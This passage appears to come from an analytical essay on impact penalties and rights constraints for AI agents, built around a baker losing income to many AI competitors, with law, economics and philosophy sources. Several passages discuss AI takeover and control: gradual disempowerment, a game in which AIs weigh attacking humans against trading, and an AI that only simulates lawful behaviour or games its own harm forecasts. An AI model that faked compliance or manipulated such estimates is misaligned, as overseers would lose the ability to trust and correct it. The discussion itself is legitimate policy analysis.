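One reply is to question whether anything has gone wrong when two acceptable risks add up. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints exist because of the status of individual people, and that a group isn't a further person with rights of its own. If two skiers each have a 4% chance of being innocent, neither is exposed to more than the threshold allows. The 7.84% is the chance that at least one of them is innocent, and no single person bears that risk.

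This suggests a rule that a machine could follow, although Aboodi and colleagues weren't writing about machines. The AI would keep a running total of the risk it imposes on each person. If its 1,000 decisions affect 1,000 different people, each person faces a 0.1% chance of a violation, and all the decisions pass. If they all affect the baker, her total would reach 63%, so the AI would have to stop long before then. The rule allows the first set of decisions even though about one of the 1,000 people will probably suffer a violation. AIs that deal with the same person would also have to share their totals.

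A designer could instead limit the total risk from everything the AI does. This removes Huemer's paradox, because whether the second act is permissible now depends on whether the agent has done the first. But an AI that had reached the limit could not act, even if its next plan was safer and more useful than anything it had done.

Another option is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm absolutely but sometimes permits harm that the agent foresees and doesn't intend. A pilot who bombs a military target can't be sure that no civilians will die, but he may be sure that he isn't trying to kill them. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions, and that the doctrine doesn't settle how to treat someone who may or may not be innocent, such as the skier. The doctrine would forbid an AI to commit sabotage but allow it to risk an unlucky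 choice of recipe. However, it would also excuse carelessness, and a rights constraint should prevent the damage an AI causes because it never checked whose oven it was moving.

*Threshold deontology* holds that ordinary benefits can't justify violating a right but that a sufficiently large benefit can. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated when nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the AI detects a gas leak in the baker's locked shop and can turn off the supply only by breaking in. A strict constraint would forbid it to enter, even though the street might burn. Many legal systems allow people to enter property in such an emergency. A designer who copies rights from the law can include that exception in the definition of the right and keep the constraint strict.

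The simplest way to apply threshold deontology more generally is to make *P* large but finite and multiply it by the chance of a violation. With *P* = 10,000, a 0.01% chance subtracts 1 from an option's score. Gentle entry then scores 39 and full speed 29, while sabotage scores −9,850. The AI can still act, and a small difference in risk no longer outweighs a large loss. Two risks subtract twice as much as one, so there is no sudden jump from permissible to forbidden.

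The drawback is that an AI with this penalty would sabotage the oven for a reward above about 10,090. The designer can prevent this by capping the reward counted for any single plan. With a cap of 1,000, the AI would never choose a plan that was certain to violate someone's rights. But a plan with a 5% chance of a violation carries a penalty of only 500, so the AI would accept it for a reward of 600 if nobody lost anything else. An AI that made this choice a hundred times would violate about five people's rights.

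Weighing can also go wrong when probabilities are tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximizing expected value may give implausible weight to very small chances of enormous outcomes. For example, an AI with a finite *P* and no limit on its reward might sabotage an oven for a one-in-a-million chance of an astronomical profit. The problem of risk is therefore not a reason to abandon the priority of rights altogether.

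A designer can combine the replies, using a strict filter where the AI is fairly sure and a penalty where the chances are small. Suppose the filter removes any plan that would raise someone's total risk of a violation above 1%, and the penalty multiplies each remaining chance of a violation by a *P* of 10,000. The AI then maximizes its task reward minus half the loss to others and minus this expected penalty. Sabotage fails the filter however large its reward. If gentle and full-speed entry each carry a 0.01% risk, both pass, and the AI enters gently because that scores 39 rather than 29. If the risk of gentle entry alone were 0.2%, its penalty would be 20 and its score would fall to 20, so the AI would enter at full speed instead. To avoid a small chance of violating people's rights, it would impose a certain, lawful loss of an extra 40. With a *P* of 1,000, gentle entry would score 38 and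 full-speed entry 29.9, so the AI would enter gently again.

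## What happens when many small lawful losses add up?

The rules so far apply to what one AI does on one street. But the baker can also lose her income to a thousand AI agents that work for different owners. One supplies rolls to an office that used to buy hers, another plans a family's shopping and picks a cheaper loaf, and each costs her 0.1 a month. She would hardly notice any one of these losses, but together they add up to her whole monthly income of 100.

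### One AI that takes many small steps

Small steps alone don't defeat an impact penalty. Suppose a single AI takes the whole 100 in 1,000 steps of 0.1, and the penalty compares the baker's income after each step with what it would be if the AI had done nothing. If nothing else affects her income, the losses add up exactly:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (Y_{t-1} - Y_t) = Y_0 - Y_n$$

*Y*ₜ is her income after step *t*. Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the total loss of 100 remains. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the AI's penalty is 0.08 at each step and 80 in total.

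The AI may still take everything. If each step earns the owner 0.09, every step is worth taking. By the end, the owner has gained 90, the AI has incurred a penalty of 80, and the baker has nothing left. The penalty measured her loss correctly, but its weight was too low to prevent that loss.

Adding up small losses can also overstate the harm. If the penalty counts only losses, and a person's income falls by 10, recovers, and falls by 10 again, the AI is penalized for a loss of 20 although the person is only 10 worse off.

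### A thousand AIs below the tolerance

A designer will probably want the penalty to ignore tiny losses, because almost everything an AI does causes someone some loss, and forecasts of such small effects are mostly noise. Suppose the penalty ignores the first 0.5 of any loss an agent causes. If each of the thousand agents takes 0.1, the baker loses the entire income of 100 and no agent is penalized. A single agent that took all 100 at once would be penalized for 99.5.

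One AI could also exploit the tolerance by dividing a loss of 60 into 120 steps of 0.5. Its designer can prevent this by applying the tolerance to a running total for each person, as with the risk of violating someone's rights. But a thousand agents from different developers have no shared total. Each would need a tolerance of 0.0005 to keep the combined loss to 0.5. No AI can forecast a baker's income that accurately, and each designer would need to know how many other agents there were.

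### Losses that would happen anyway

Removing the tolerance doesn't help if someone else would have caused the same loss. Suppose the baker sells bread and cakes and needs both trades to pay her rent. One AI is ready to open a bread shop next door, and another is ready to open a cake shop. If either opens, she closes and takes a job that pays 40, so she loses 60. Each owner would earn 30 whether or not the other opens.

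With a weight of 0.8, an AI that expects to be the only newcomer stays out, because the penalty of 48 is more than the 30 its owner would earn. But if the bread seller expects the cake shop to open, the baker will lose her 60 anyway. The bread shop adds nothing to her loss, so its penalty is zero and it opens. The cake seller can reason the same way. Both shops then open, neither AI incurs a penalty, and the baker goes out of business. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, because either cause would have been enough on its own.

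The bread seller may open its shop even if it isn't certain that the cake shop will open. If it thinks there is a 40% chance of that, its own shop adds an expected loss of 0.6 × 60 = 36. The penalty is then 28.8, which is less than 30, so the bread seller opens.

Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if two AIs each expected the other to hold back, both would stay out, and the baker would keep her shop.

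It is hard to see the mistake in the bread seller's calculation without considering both decisions together. If the cake shop is certain to open, staying out costs the bread seller's owner 30 a month and doesn't help the baker.

The opposite error, counting the same loss twice, is also possible. Suppose the baker would lose no income if she lost either trade alone, but would lose 60 if she lost both. If both shops open, each AI is penalized for the full 60, because she would have lost nothing if its shop had not opened. The two penalties then cover a total loss of 120, though she lost only 60.

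### When the last losses hurt most

If the baker loses the first 10 of her 100, she might have to skip a holiday, but if she loses the last 10, she might go without food. A penalty proportional to the money lost would be the same for both. Suppose instead that the harm of losing *L* is *L*²/100, so losing all 100 does harm of 100. Losing the first 10 then does harm of 1, and losing the last 10 does harm of 100 − 81 = 19.

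If ten AIs each take 10, one after another, and each knows what she has already lost, their penalties (before weighting) add up to the correct 100. If they all act at once and each assumes it is the only one, each counts harm of 1, and the total is only 10. If each instead correctly expects the other nine to act, each counts harm of 19, and the total is 190.

### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a dial up a thousand tiny steps until the victim is in agony. They then change their method so that each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial up by one step. No victim can feel a single step, so each torturer can claim to have hurt nobody, but the victims all end up in the same agony as before.

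AIs could do the same with incomes. Suppose each baker earns 100. If 1,000 AIs each took one baker's whole income, each AI would be penalized for 99.5. If each AI instead took 0.1 from each of 1,000 bakers, every baker would still lose everything, but no AI would be penalized because each loss would be within the tolerance. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

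In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues instead that such acts do make a difference. One example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a shop that orders them in crates of 25. About one purchase in 25 triggers an order for a whole crate, even though a single purchase seems to have no effect on how many chickens the shop orders. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase that is should expect to cause the sale of one chicken on average.

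A penalty can count how many goals the baker can afford from the earlier list of ten, which cost 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 a month. The first agent lowers the baker's income to 99.9 and puts the most expensive goal out of reach. The next 99 agents lower it further without removing another goal. The 101st removes the second most expensive goal, and the pattern continues. Only ten of the thousand agents remove a goal, but an agent that doesn't know its place in the queue has a 1% chance of being one of them. If each agent is penalized for that expected loss, the thousand penalties add up to the loss of all ten goals. If the designer rounds the 1% chance down to zero, the agents receive no penalty for removing all ten.

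Julia Nefsky, one of Kagan's critics, denies that every such case contains a trigger. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. One more pint gives each man one extra drop. Nefsky thinks that a pint can help to relieve their thirst even if no particular pint changes how much they suffer.

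This dispute matters less for incomes than for pain or thirst, because the baker can find a loss of 0.1 in her accounts. Overdetermination is a bigger problem, because Kagan's averaging helps only while the bread seller is unsure what the cake seller will do.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren propose a rule that would cover both shops. Someone has a reason to refrain from an act, they argue, if it adds to some quantity, such as greenhouse gases in the air, that harms people because enough others add to it too. Both shops add to the trade the baker has lost, so both AIs would have a reason not to open them. Nefsky replies that taking part is a convincing reason only if we already assume that the act does something towards the result. If taking part only meant showing concern, someone could hold up a supportive banner instead of giving the pint of water. Likewise, an AI could put a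 sympathetic notice in its window and still open the shop.

Nefsky also objects that Wieland and van Oeveren include groups that are merely possible. That would give someone a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would die in the crush if the whole city walked down it at once. A penalty based on what would happen if every AI did the same would have this fault. It could block a town's first bakery, because a thousand bakeries there would ruin one another.

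If only one copy of a model holds back, it might make no difference to the baker. But a designer, unlike any of the torturers, can change what every copy does by changing the model.

### From one street to a whole economy

Calculating a penalty for one street also means treating the rest of the economy as fixed. The baker's loss stays at 60 only because she can find a job that pays 40. Suppose 1,000 bakers lose their shops in the same year and all look for work in an occupation that employs 10,000 people at 40 a month. If each newcomer lowers the wage by 0.015, it falls to 25. Each AI's entry then costs the people already in those jobs 150 in total, more than twice what the baker expected to lose. A penalty with a tolerance of 0.5 per person would not count this loss, because each of them loses only 0.015. Employers save the same 150, so a penalty on net losses would not count it either.

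*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long series of changes like these could leave humanity without influence over its future, even if no AI tries to seize power. In this account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaces workers, people lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits also have less reason to listen to citizens.

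The argument has the same structure as the bread and cake shop example. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, so its restraint protects few jobs. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the process. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to prevent disempowerment, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

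*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, disputes how far this could go. It points out that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax whatever AIs earned. On this view, a few people would probably hold most of the power, unless the AIs worked against their owners' interests. It also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could see it coming and agree to stop. It adds that people would have time to understand the harm and respond because it would come slowly.

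These are good objections to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. But they give the baker little reassurance, since the notes concede that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. Her position would also be more fragile than it is now, because if she lost her savings, she would have no work to go back to.

Jedlička makes a different complaint, that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. People have organised against technologies in the past and changed how others used them, and Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive. That could interrupt the process, but people have to recognise a common cause before they can organise, and the baker, whose many small losses each come from a different agent, has nobody in particular to oppose.

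### What payroll and share prices show

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing the value of people's skills comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow millions of workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

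*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the authors' own summary, reports that since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. This produces the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has changed much less than employment.

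If AI leads firms to hire fewer graduates, an impact penalty could easily miss the loss. A graduate whom nobody hires has no income to lose, so a penalty on falls in income would not apply. A penalty on reductions in what people could achieve would have to count her chance of getting a job. If twenty firms each hire one person fewer, each decision lowers that chance only slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, so the findings don't establish that AI is responsible. Remote work is another possible explanation, because many of the jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. The gap remains when the researchers control for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national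 surveys. Some of the trends also began before many people used generative AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

Sceptics mostly cite data on graduates as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. It concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, graduates were losing ground to other workers well before ChatGPT, and only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. Both findings count against AI as the main cause of graduate unemployment, but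 they don't rule out a narrower effect on the exposed occupations, because 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly.

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a finding that seems to point the other way. The economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the following two years. But growth may explain both the investment and the hiring. Lawful devaluation also harms a firm's competitors. The AI's bakery may well be hiring while the bakery next door lets its assistant go, and a study of the firms that adopt AI would miss much of that harm.

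Share prices give evidence about businesses rather than skills. In May 2023, the American homework-help company Chegg lost almost half its market value in a day after its chief executive said that students' interest in ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. The claim that ChatGPT caused the slowdown comes from the company itself.

The sale price of the baker's shop reflects the total future losses that buyers expect. If buyers foresaw the thousand agents, they would offer less for the shop before most of those agents had taken anything. A penalty based on the sale price might then assign the whole loss to the first agent, if its arrival alerted the buyers.

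### Three ways to count the total

A designer or a regulator could try to count the losses together. The table compares three rules that do this with a rule that judges each agent separately, and shows how much of the baker's loss each would count in two of the examples. Every rule except the last uses a tolerance of 0.5.

| Rule | A thousand agents take 0.1 each | Bread and cake shops both open |
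|---|---|---|
| Each agent judged separately | 0 | 0 |
| Losses counted from a fixed past income | 99.5 | 0 |
| All copies of a model judged as one | 99.5 if all are copies of one model | 59.5 if both are copies of one model, otherwise 0 |
| Shared budget of 30 | stops the loss at 30 | neither may open |

The first remedy measures the baker's total loss from her income on some past date. If each AI were penalized for her whole loss, a thousand AIs would each be penalized for the same 100, and AIs would again have a reason to keep human newcomers out. It works better to use the past income only to set the penalty rate, and to penalize each AI for the loss it adds. The tolerance then covers the first 0.5 she loses, whoever causes the loss. If each further loss counts as more harmful than the one before, an AI that takes her last 10 receives a penalty of 19. But AIs would then have a reason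 to act early, since earlier losses carry smaller penalties. The rule also doesn't account for overdetermination, because the second shop still adds nothing to her loss.

Each developer could build this rule into its own systems, and a regulator could test whether the systems follow it. Measuring income is harder, because tax authorities learn people's incomes late and payroll companies don't cover most of the self-employed. The baker could report her own income, but she would gain by understating it. The date would also need updating, since a past income becomes a worse estimate each year of what she would be earning without AI.

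The second remedy compares a world in which every copy of a model follows its policy with one in which none does. The definition of disempowerment that Yang and colleagues use already compares whole policies rather than single actions, so it can easily be extended to all the copies. If the bread seller and the cake seller run on the same model, their joint effect is the full 60, and neither copy is excused by what the other does. The developer could divide the total equally to set a penalty for each copy. Kagan objects to using such shares to judge right and wrong, because a person's share of a result doesn't show what her own act changed. Equal shares make more sense for training a model, since the developer chooses for all the copies.

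Only the developer could make this comparison, using records of what copies of its model do for different customers. Many customers would refuse to let it combine those records, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to run has no records to combine. Yang and colleagues add that weighing the empowerment of several bystanders may require an unrealistic knowledge of what each of them can do. Competition law could also be an obstacle. If copies of one model set prices for two rival bakeries, a joint penalty on the bakeries' losses would discourage each copy from undercutting the other, which could look much like a cartel.

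A shared budget would work across developers. A public body would limit how much AI systems together may take from a person or an occupation, and each AI would have to claim a share of that amount before acting. Kagan's fishing village survives in a similar way if each fisher keeps to a fixed catch. With a budget of 30 for the baker, 300 of the thousand agents could go ahead. Neither the bread shop nor the cake shop could open, because either would take 60 from her.

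The budget would also stop competition that does more good than harm. If each agent would save its customers 0.15 a month, keeping the 700 out leaves the baker 70 better off but the customers 105 worse off. Human newcomers wouldn't need a share of the budget, so the baker might lose the 70 to them anyway.

A budget for each person would require a public record of everybody's losses and their causes. A budget for each occupation is more realistic, and it could use the employment figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update every month. But those figures can't yet separate the effects of AI from the effects of other changes, so a regulator who relied on them might penalize developers for a recession. The average for bakers could also look healthy while one baker lost everything. Enforcement would need a law covering every developer whose systems compete in the market, because a developer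 that stayed out of a voluntary budget could take whatever trade the others had given up.

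## Would it be better to change the rights or compensate the losers?

A legislature that could impose a shared budget on every developer could also choose simpler remedies. It could give the baker a right to the value of her business, which the AI's rights constraint would then cover. Or it could let the AI compete and have the AI's owner or the tax office pay her for what she loses. The AI would need no impact penalty in either case.

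### A veto, a price or neither

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separate two decisions a state must make. The first is who holds an *entitlement*, for example whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have silence. The second is how to protect it. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a value set by a public body. The holder of an *inalienable* entitlement may not sell it.

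In the baker's case, the AI's owner holds the entitlement because he is free to compete. The baker usually can't buy it from him, since competition law generally forbids a business from paying a rival not to compete. Calabresi and Melamed give harm to third parties as one reason for banning some sales, and here the third parties would be the customers.

Suppose the legislature gives the baker a claim to the value of her business and protects it with a property rule. In case A (ordinary entry), the owner would gain 60 a month and she would lose 60, so he could offer her at most 60, which is the least she would accept. The customers would gain 90, so a deal that included them could leave everyone better off, but someone would have to collect the money from 300 people.

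Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a park to describe the same difficulty. A thousand people each own a plot worth $8,000 to them, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the townspeople and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, but the park may never open because owners have a reason to hold out for more money and townspeople have a reason to pretend they don't want it and let others pay. A company that wanted to open bakeries in a thousand towns would face both problems.

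AI might make such bargaining faster and cheaper, which would weaken one argument for liability rules. However, *Optional Law in Property* notes that many later writers dispute whether property rules are more efficient even when bargaining is cheap. Faster bargaining also doesn't reveal what a person who is holding out would really accept.

A liability rule doesn't require anyone's consent, but someone still has to pay. The table shows three ways to cover the baker's loss in case A.

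| Who pays the baker | Owner | Baker | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +60 | −60 | +90 |
| The owner | 0 | 0 | +90 |
| Customers, through a tax on bread | +60 | 0 | +30 |
| Everyone who gains, through a 40% levy | +36 | 0 | +54 |

If the owner compensates the baker, he faces the same incentive as under a penalty with a weight of 1 on her loss, but she receives the money. In case B (the price war), the owner gains 60 while the baker and the customers lose a total of 90, so no levy on the gains could cover all the losses.

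Making competitors pay would discourage useful entry, because the owner would owe the baker for her loss but couldn't charge the customers for their whole gain. If he earned 50 and the customers gained 100, the total benefit would be the same as in case A, but he would stay out. Every price cut could lead to a similar claim. A baker with a guaranteed income would also have less reason to improve her bread, and one whose shop was already failing could blame the nearest newcomer. Officials would have to work out how much of her loss the newcomer caused, and Calabresi and Melamed admit that an official valuation may not reflect what a thing is worth to someone attached to it.

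### When a government has to pay for lost value

American courts have long had to decide when a fall in value requires compensation, because the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), a company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine the coal underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk of damage. Pennsylvania later banned mining that made houses sink. Holmes, by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, and that this one did. But he thought government could hardly function if it had to pay for every fall in value that a new law caused.

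In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court named three factors that help decide whether a regulation goes far enough to count as a taking: its economic impact on the owner, its interference with expectations on which the owner based an investment, and the character of the government's action. A physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a programme that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". The city had refused to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The court found no taking, partly because the company could keep using the station as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return. It cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their land's value and received no compensation.

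By these standards, the baker would probably get no compensation even if a new law had caused her loss in case A. She loses 60% of her income, but she still runs her shop and was never promised that nobody else would bake on the street. Owners have also lost in court when the government's only act was to admit a competitor. Massachusetts chartered a second bridge beside a toll bridge in Boston, and the Supreme Court held in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837) that the first company had no exclusive right to the traffic. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by Chicago taxi owners after the city let in services such as Uber. Posner wrote that a taxi licence is a right to operate a taxi, not a right to keep competitors out.

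Private competitors are even further from having to compensate the losers. The constitutional rule binds only governments, for good reasons. A government can impose a loss by force and spread the cost of compensation across all taxpayers. A competitor can only make an offer that customers are free to refuse, and it can't tax the people who benefit. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) shows why it matters how a loss is caused. The company lost customers because the Army took over its plant during the Second World War and left it no way to serve them, not because a rival laundry was cheaper. The Supreme Court held that it could claim for a lasting loss of custom.

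### What compensation has achieved

Paying people from taxes avoids the problems of a claim against competitors, and nobody has to work out which of a thousand AI agents took the baker's customers. The United States tried this for decades through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

Evaluations of the programme have produced conflicting results. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in a study for the US Department of Labor, matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year, participants still earned about $3,300 less than their matches. Benjamin Hyman found better results in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). He used the fact that groups of workers were assigned almost at random to government investigators,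 some of whom approved more applications than others. In data on 300,000 workers, approval raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 per worker over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

Hyman's design is more convincing, because people who joined the programme may have had worse prospects than their matches in ways the records don't show. But it measures the effect on workers whose approval depended on the investigator, and those workers may not be typical.

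A smaller part of the programme offered *wage insurance*. Workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the minimum age in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself.

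The compensation was small compared with the losses. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas in the United States and found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by only about $58 per person. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, so people who are promised future compensation may not receive it.

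A version for AI would have to reach self-employed people like the baker. It would also be hard to run if applicants had to prove that AI caused their losses, since no one can yet determine that even from national employment data. Wage insurance is easier to adapt, because an official only needs to know what a person earned before and earns now.

The money could come from several sources. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (Anthropic, 2025) lists ideas including a displacement programme modelled on the one for trade, taxes on computing power or AI output, and public investment funds that own shares in AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of world output. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that, in its economic model,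 a tax on robots is worthwhile only until the workers who can no longer change occupation have retired.

A tax on AI profits alone may raise too little. In case A, the owner receives 60 of the 150 that other people gain, so the tax would have to take all of his profit to cover the baker's loss. A tax on purchases would also collect from the customers' share of the gain. The AI's owner may also live abroad, and the baker's government can then tax the bread more easily than the profit.

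A baker who loves her trade might reasonably say that money can't make up for losing it. An impact penalty is at least meant to prevent that loss. But it protects her trade by denying other people something they want, which compensation would let them have.

### The case for leaving the matter to law

Supporters of legal rules for AI would let the AI open the bakery. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The paper says that economic dislocation deserves serious attention, but sets it aside to concentrate on threats to life, liberty and the rule of law.

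Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, explain why a designer might prefer law to a company's own rules. In a democracy, people can take part in making law, officials have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts test rules against real disputes. They call obedience to law a "lower bound" for safe AI, so they allow for further safeguards. They also suggest that an AI could consult a regularly updated store of each country's laws. A legislature could then change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once by taxing cheap bread or banning price wars on small streets, and no developer would have to guess at a penalty weight.

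*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that such an AI might only simulate lawful behaviour. This is a serious problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer the penalty, since an AI could equally learn to make its forecasts of other people's losses look small.

To prevent violent conflict, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would go further and give highly capable AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts let the two sides make small trades indefinitely, with each side gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

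Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with a constant discount factor γ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994, so peace then depends on both sides being very patient.

An AI with the rights to own property and make contracts could run the bakery as a lawful competitor with no human owner, though Salib and Goldstein don't discuss this case. If the AI also had a claim to the value of its business, it could use that claim to keep out a human newcomer.

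Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep finding work because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that is better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason, if it is limited by something people don't need, such as specialized chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, which people also need. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that somebody will want some work from the baker, perhaps for much less than she earns now.

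Lawful devaluation could also weaken Salib and Goldstein's case for peace. If human work lost so much value that each trade gave the AI a payoff of 1 instead of 3, the AI would need 5,001 trades to gain more than it would by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a legal duty that might help by forbidding AIs to improve at certain tasks that people still do better. They accept that people would then lose some of the benefits of trading with AIs.

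### The case against waiting

Salib and Goldstein themselves call legal change "slow and laborious". They point out that many Americans never recovered after jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and that AI could devalue a skill in years instead of decades. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt on its own.

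AI's speed causes trouble even where good laws exist. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, will work on AI that acts at superhuman speed and scale. For example, a user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might undersell hundreds of small shops and finish before any of them could get legal help. Kolt and colleagues also note that intent, which matters a great deal in a case like the barber's, may not be an appropriate concept for AI.

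Some losses are also hard to reverse. If a new law passes three years after the baker closes, the state can compensate her, but by then her customers shop elsewhere and her assistant has moved away. A developer can remove an impact penalty much more easily than anyone can rebuild her business.

The strongest reply is that blocking a bakery also does harm, and the people it hurts may never know. Suppose a developer adopts a crude penalty that stops every new bakery until the law catches up. Each honest entry it prevents costs people 90 a month in total, and each price war it prevents saves them 30. The penalty then does more good than harm only if over three-quarters of the entries it stops are price wars. Someone who gives extra weight to ruin would accept a lower proportion. Still, the argument from urgency gives much more support to a temporary penalty that targets harmful plans, such as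 those that are profitable only if the rival leaves, than to a penalty on every loss.

### Who may choose the weight?

Any such penalty gives its designer power over other people's livelihoods. A developer could keep the honest bakery out by raising the weight on other people's losses from 0.8 to 1.1, without asking anyone in the town. The developer could also choose a list of goals that protects translators better than bakers, or set a higher weight in trades where its own clients are already established. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies already make such choices with little public scrutiny.

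A developer could answer that it can't avoid choosing, because setting the weight to zero is also a choice. Calabresi and Melamed argue similarly that when an accident victim has to bear her own loss, it is because the state has entitled the person who injured her to pay nothing.

But a weight of zero at least matches a decision that legislatures and courts have made in public, even if they had human competitors in mind. A developer who departs from it needs a better justification than its own view of how much bakers' losses should count. It has one for plans like case B, since competition law already condemns such price wars when dominant firms wage them. Case A, however, raises the question of how to share gains and losses, which a public body would have a much stronger claim to answer than a developer.

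The penalty also puts the AI's user at a disadvantage. Some proposals that Kolt and colleagues survey would give AI systems a duty of loyalty, requiring them to act strictly in their users' interests while avoiding wrongdoing. An AI that quietly passed up a lawful profit of 60 a month would break that duty. A rival's AI without the penalty would probably take the trade anyway.

The disadvantage may be small, though. In the earlier choice between four plans, the penalty led the AI to enter gently and earn 50 instead of 60. A developer could also tell users beforehand which lawful plans its AI will reject, so that those who object can go elsewhere. But many would leave, and those who stayed would bear the cost of protecting the baker without much success. A legal duty on all developers would prevent this within one country, but a translator's competitors could still run their AI from another.
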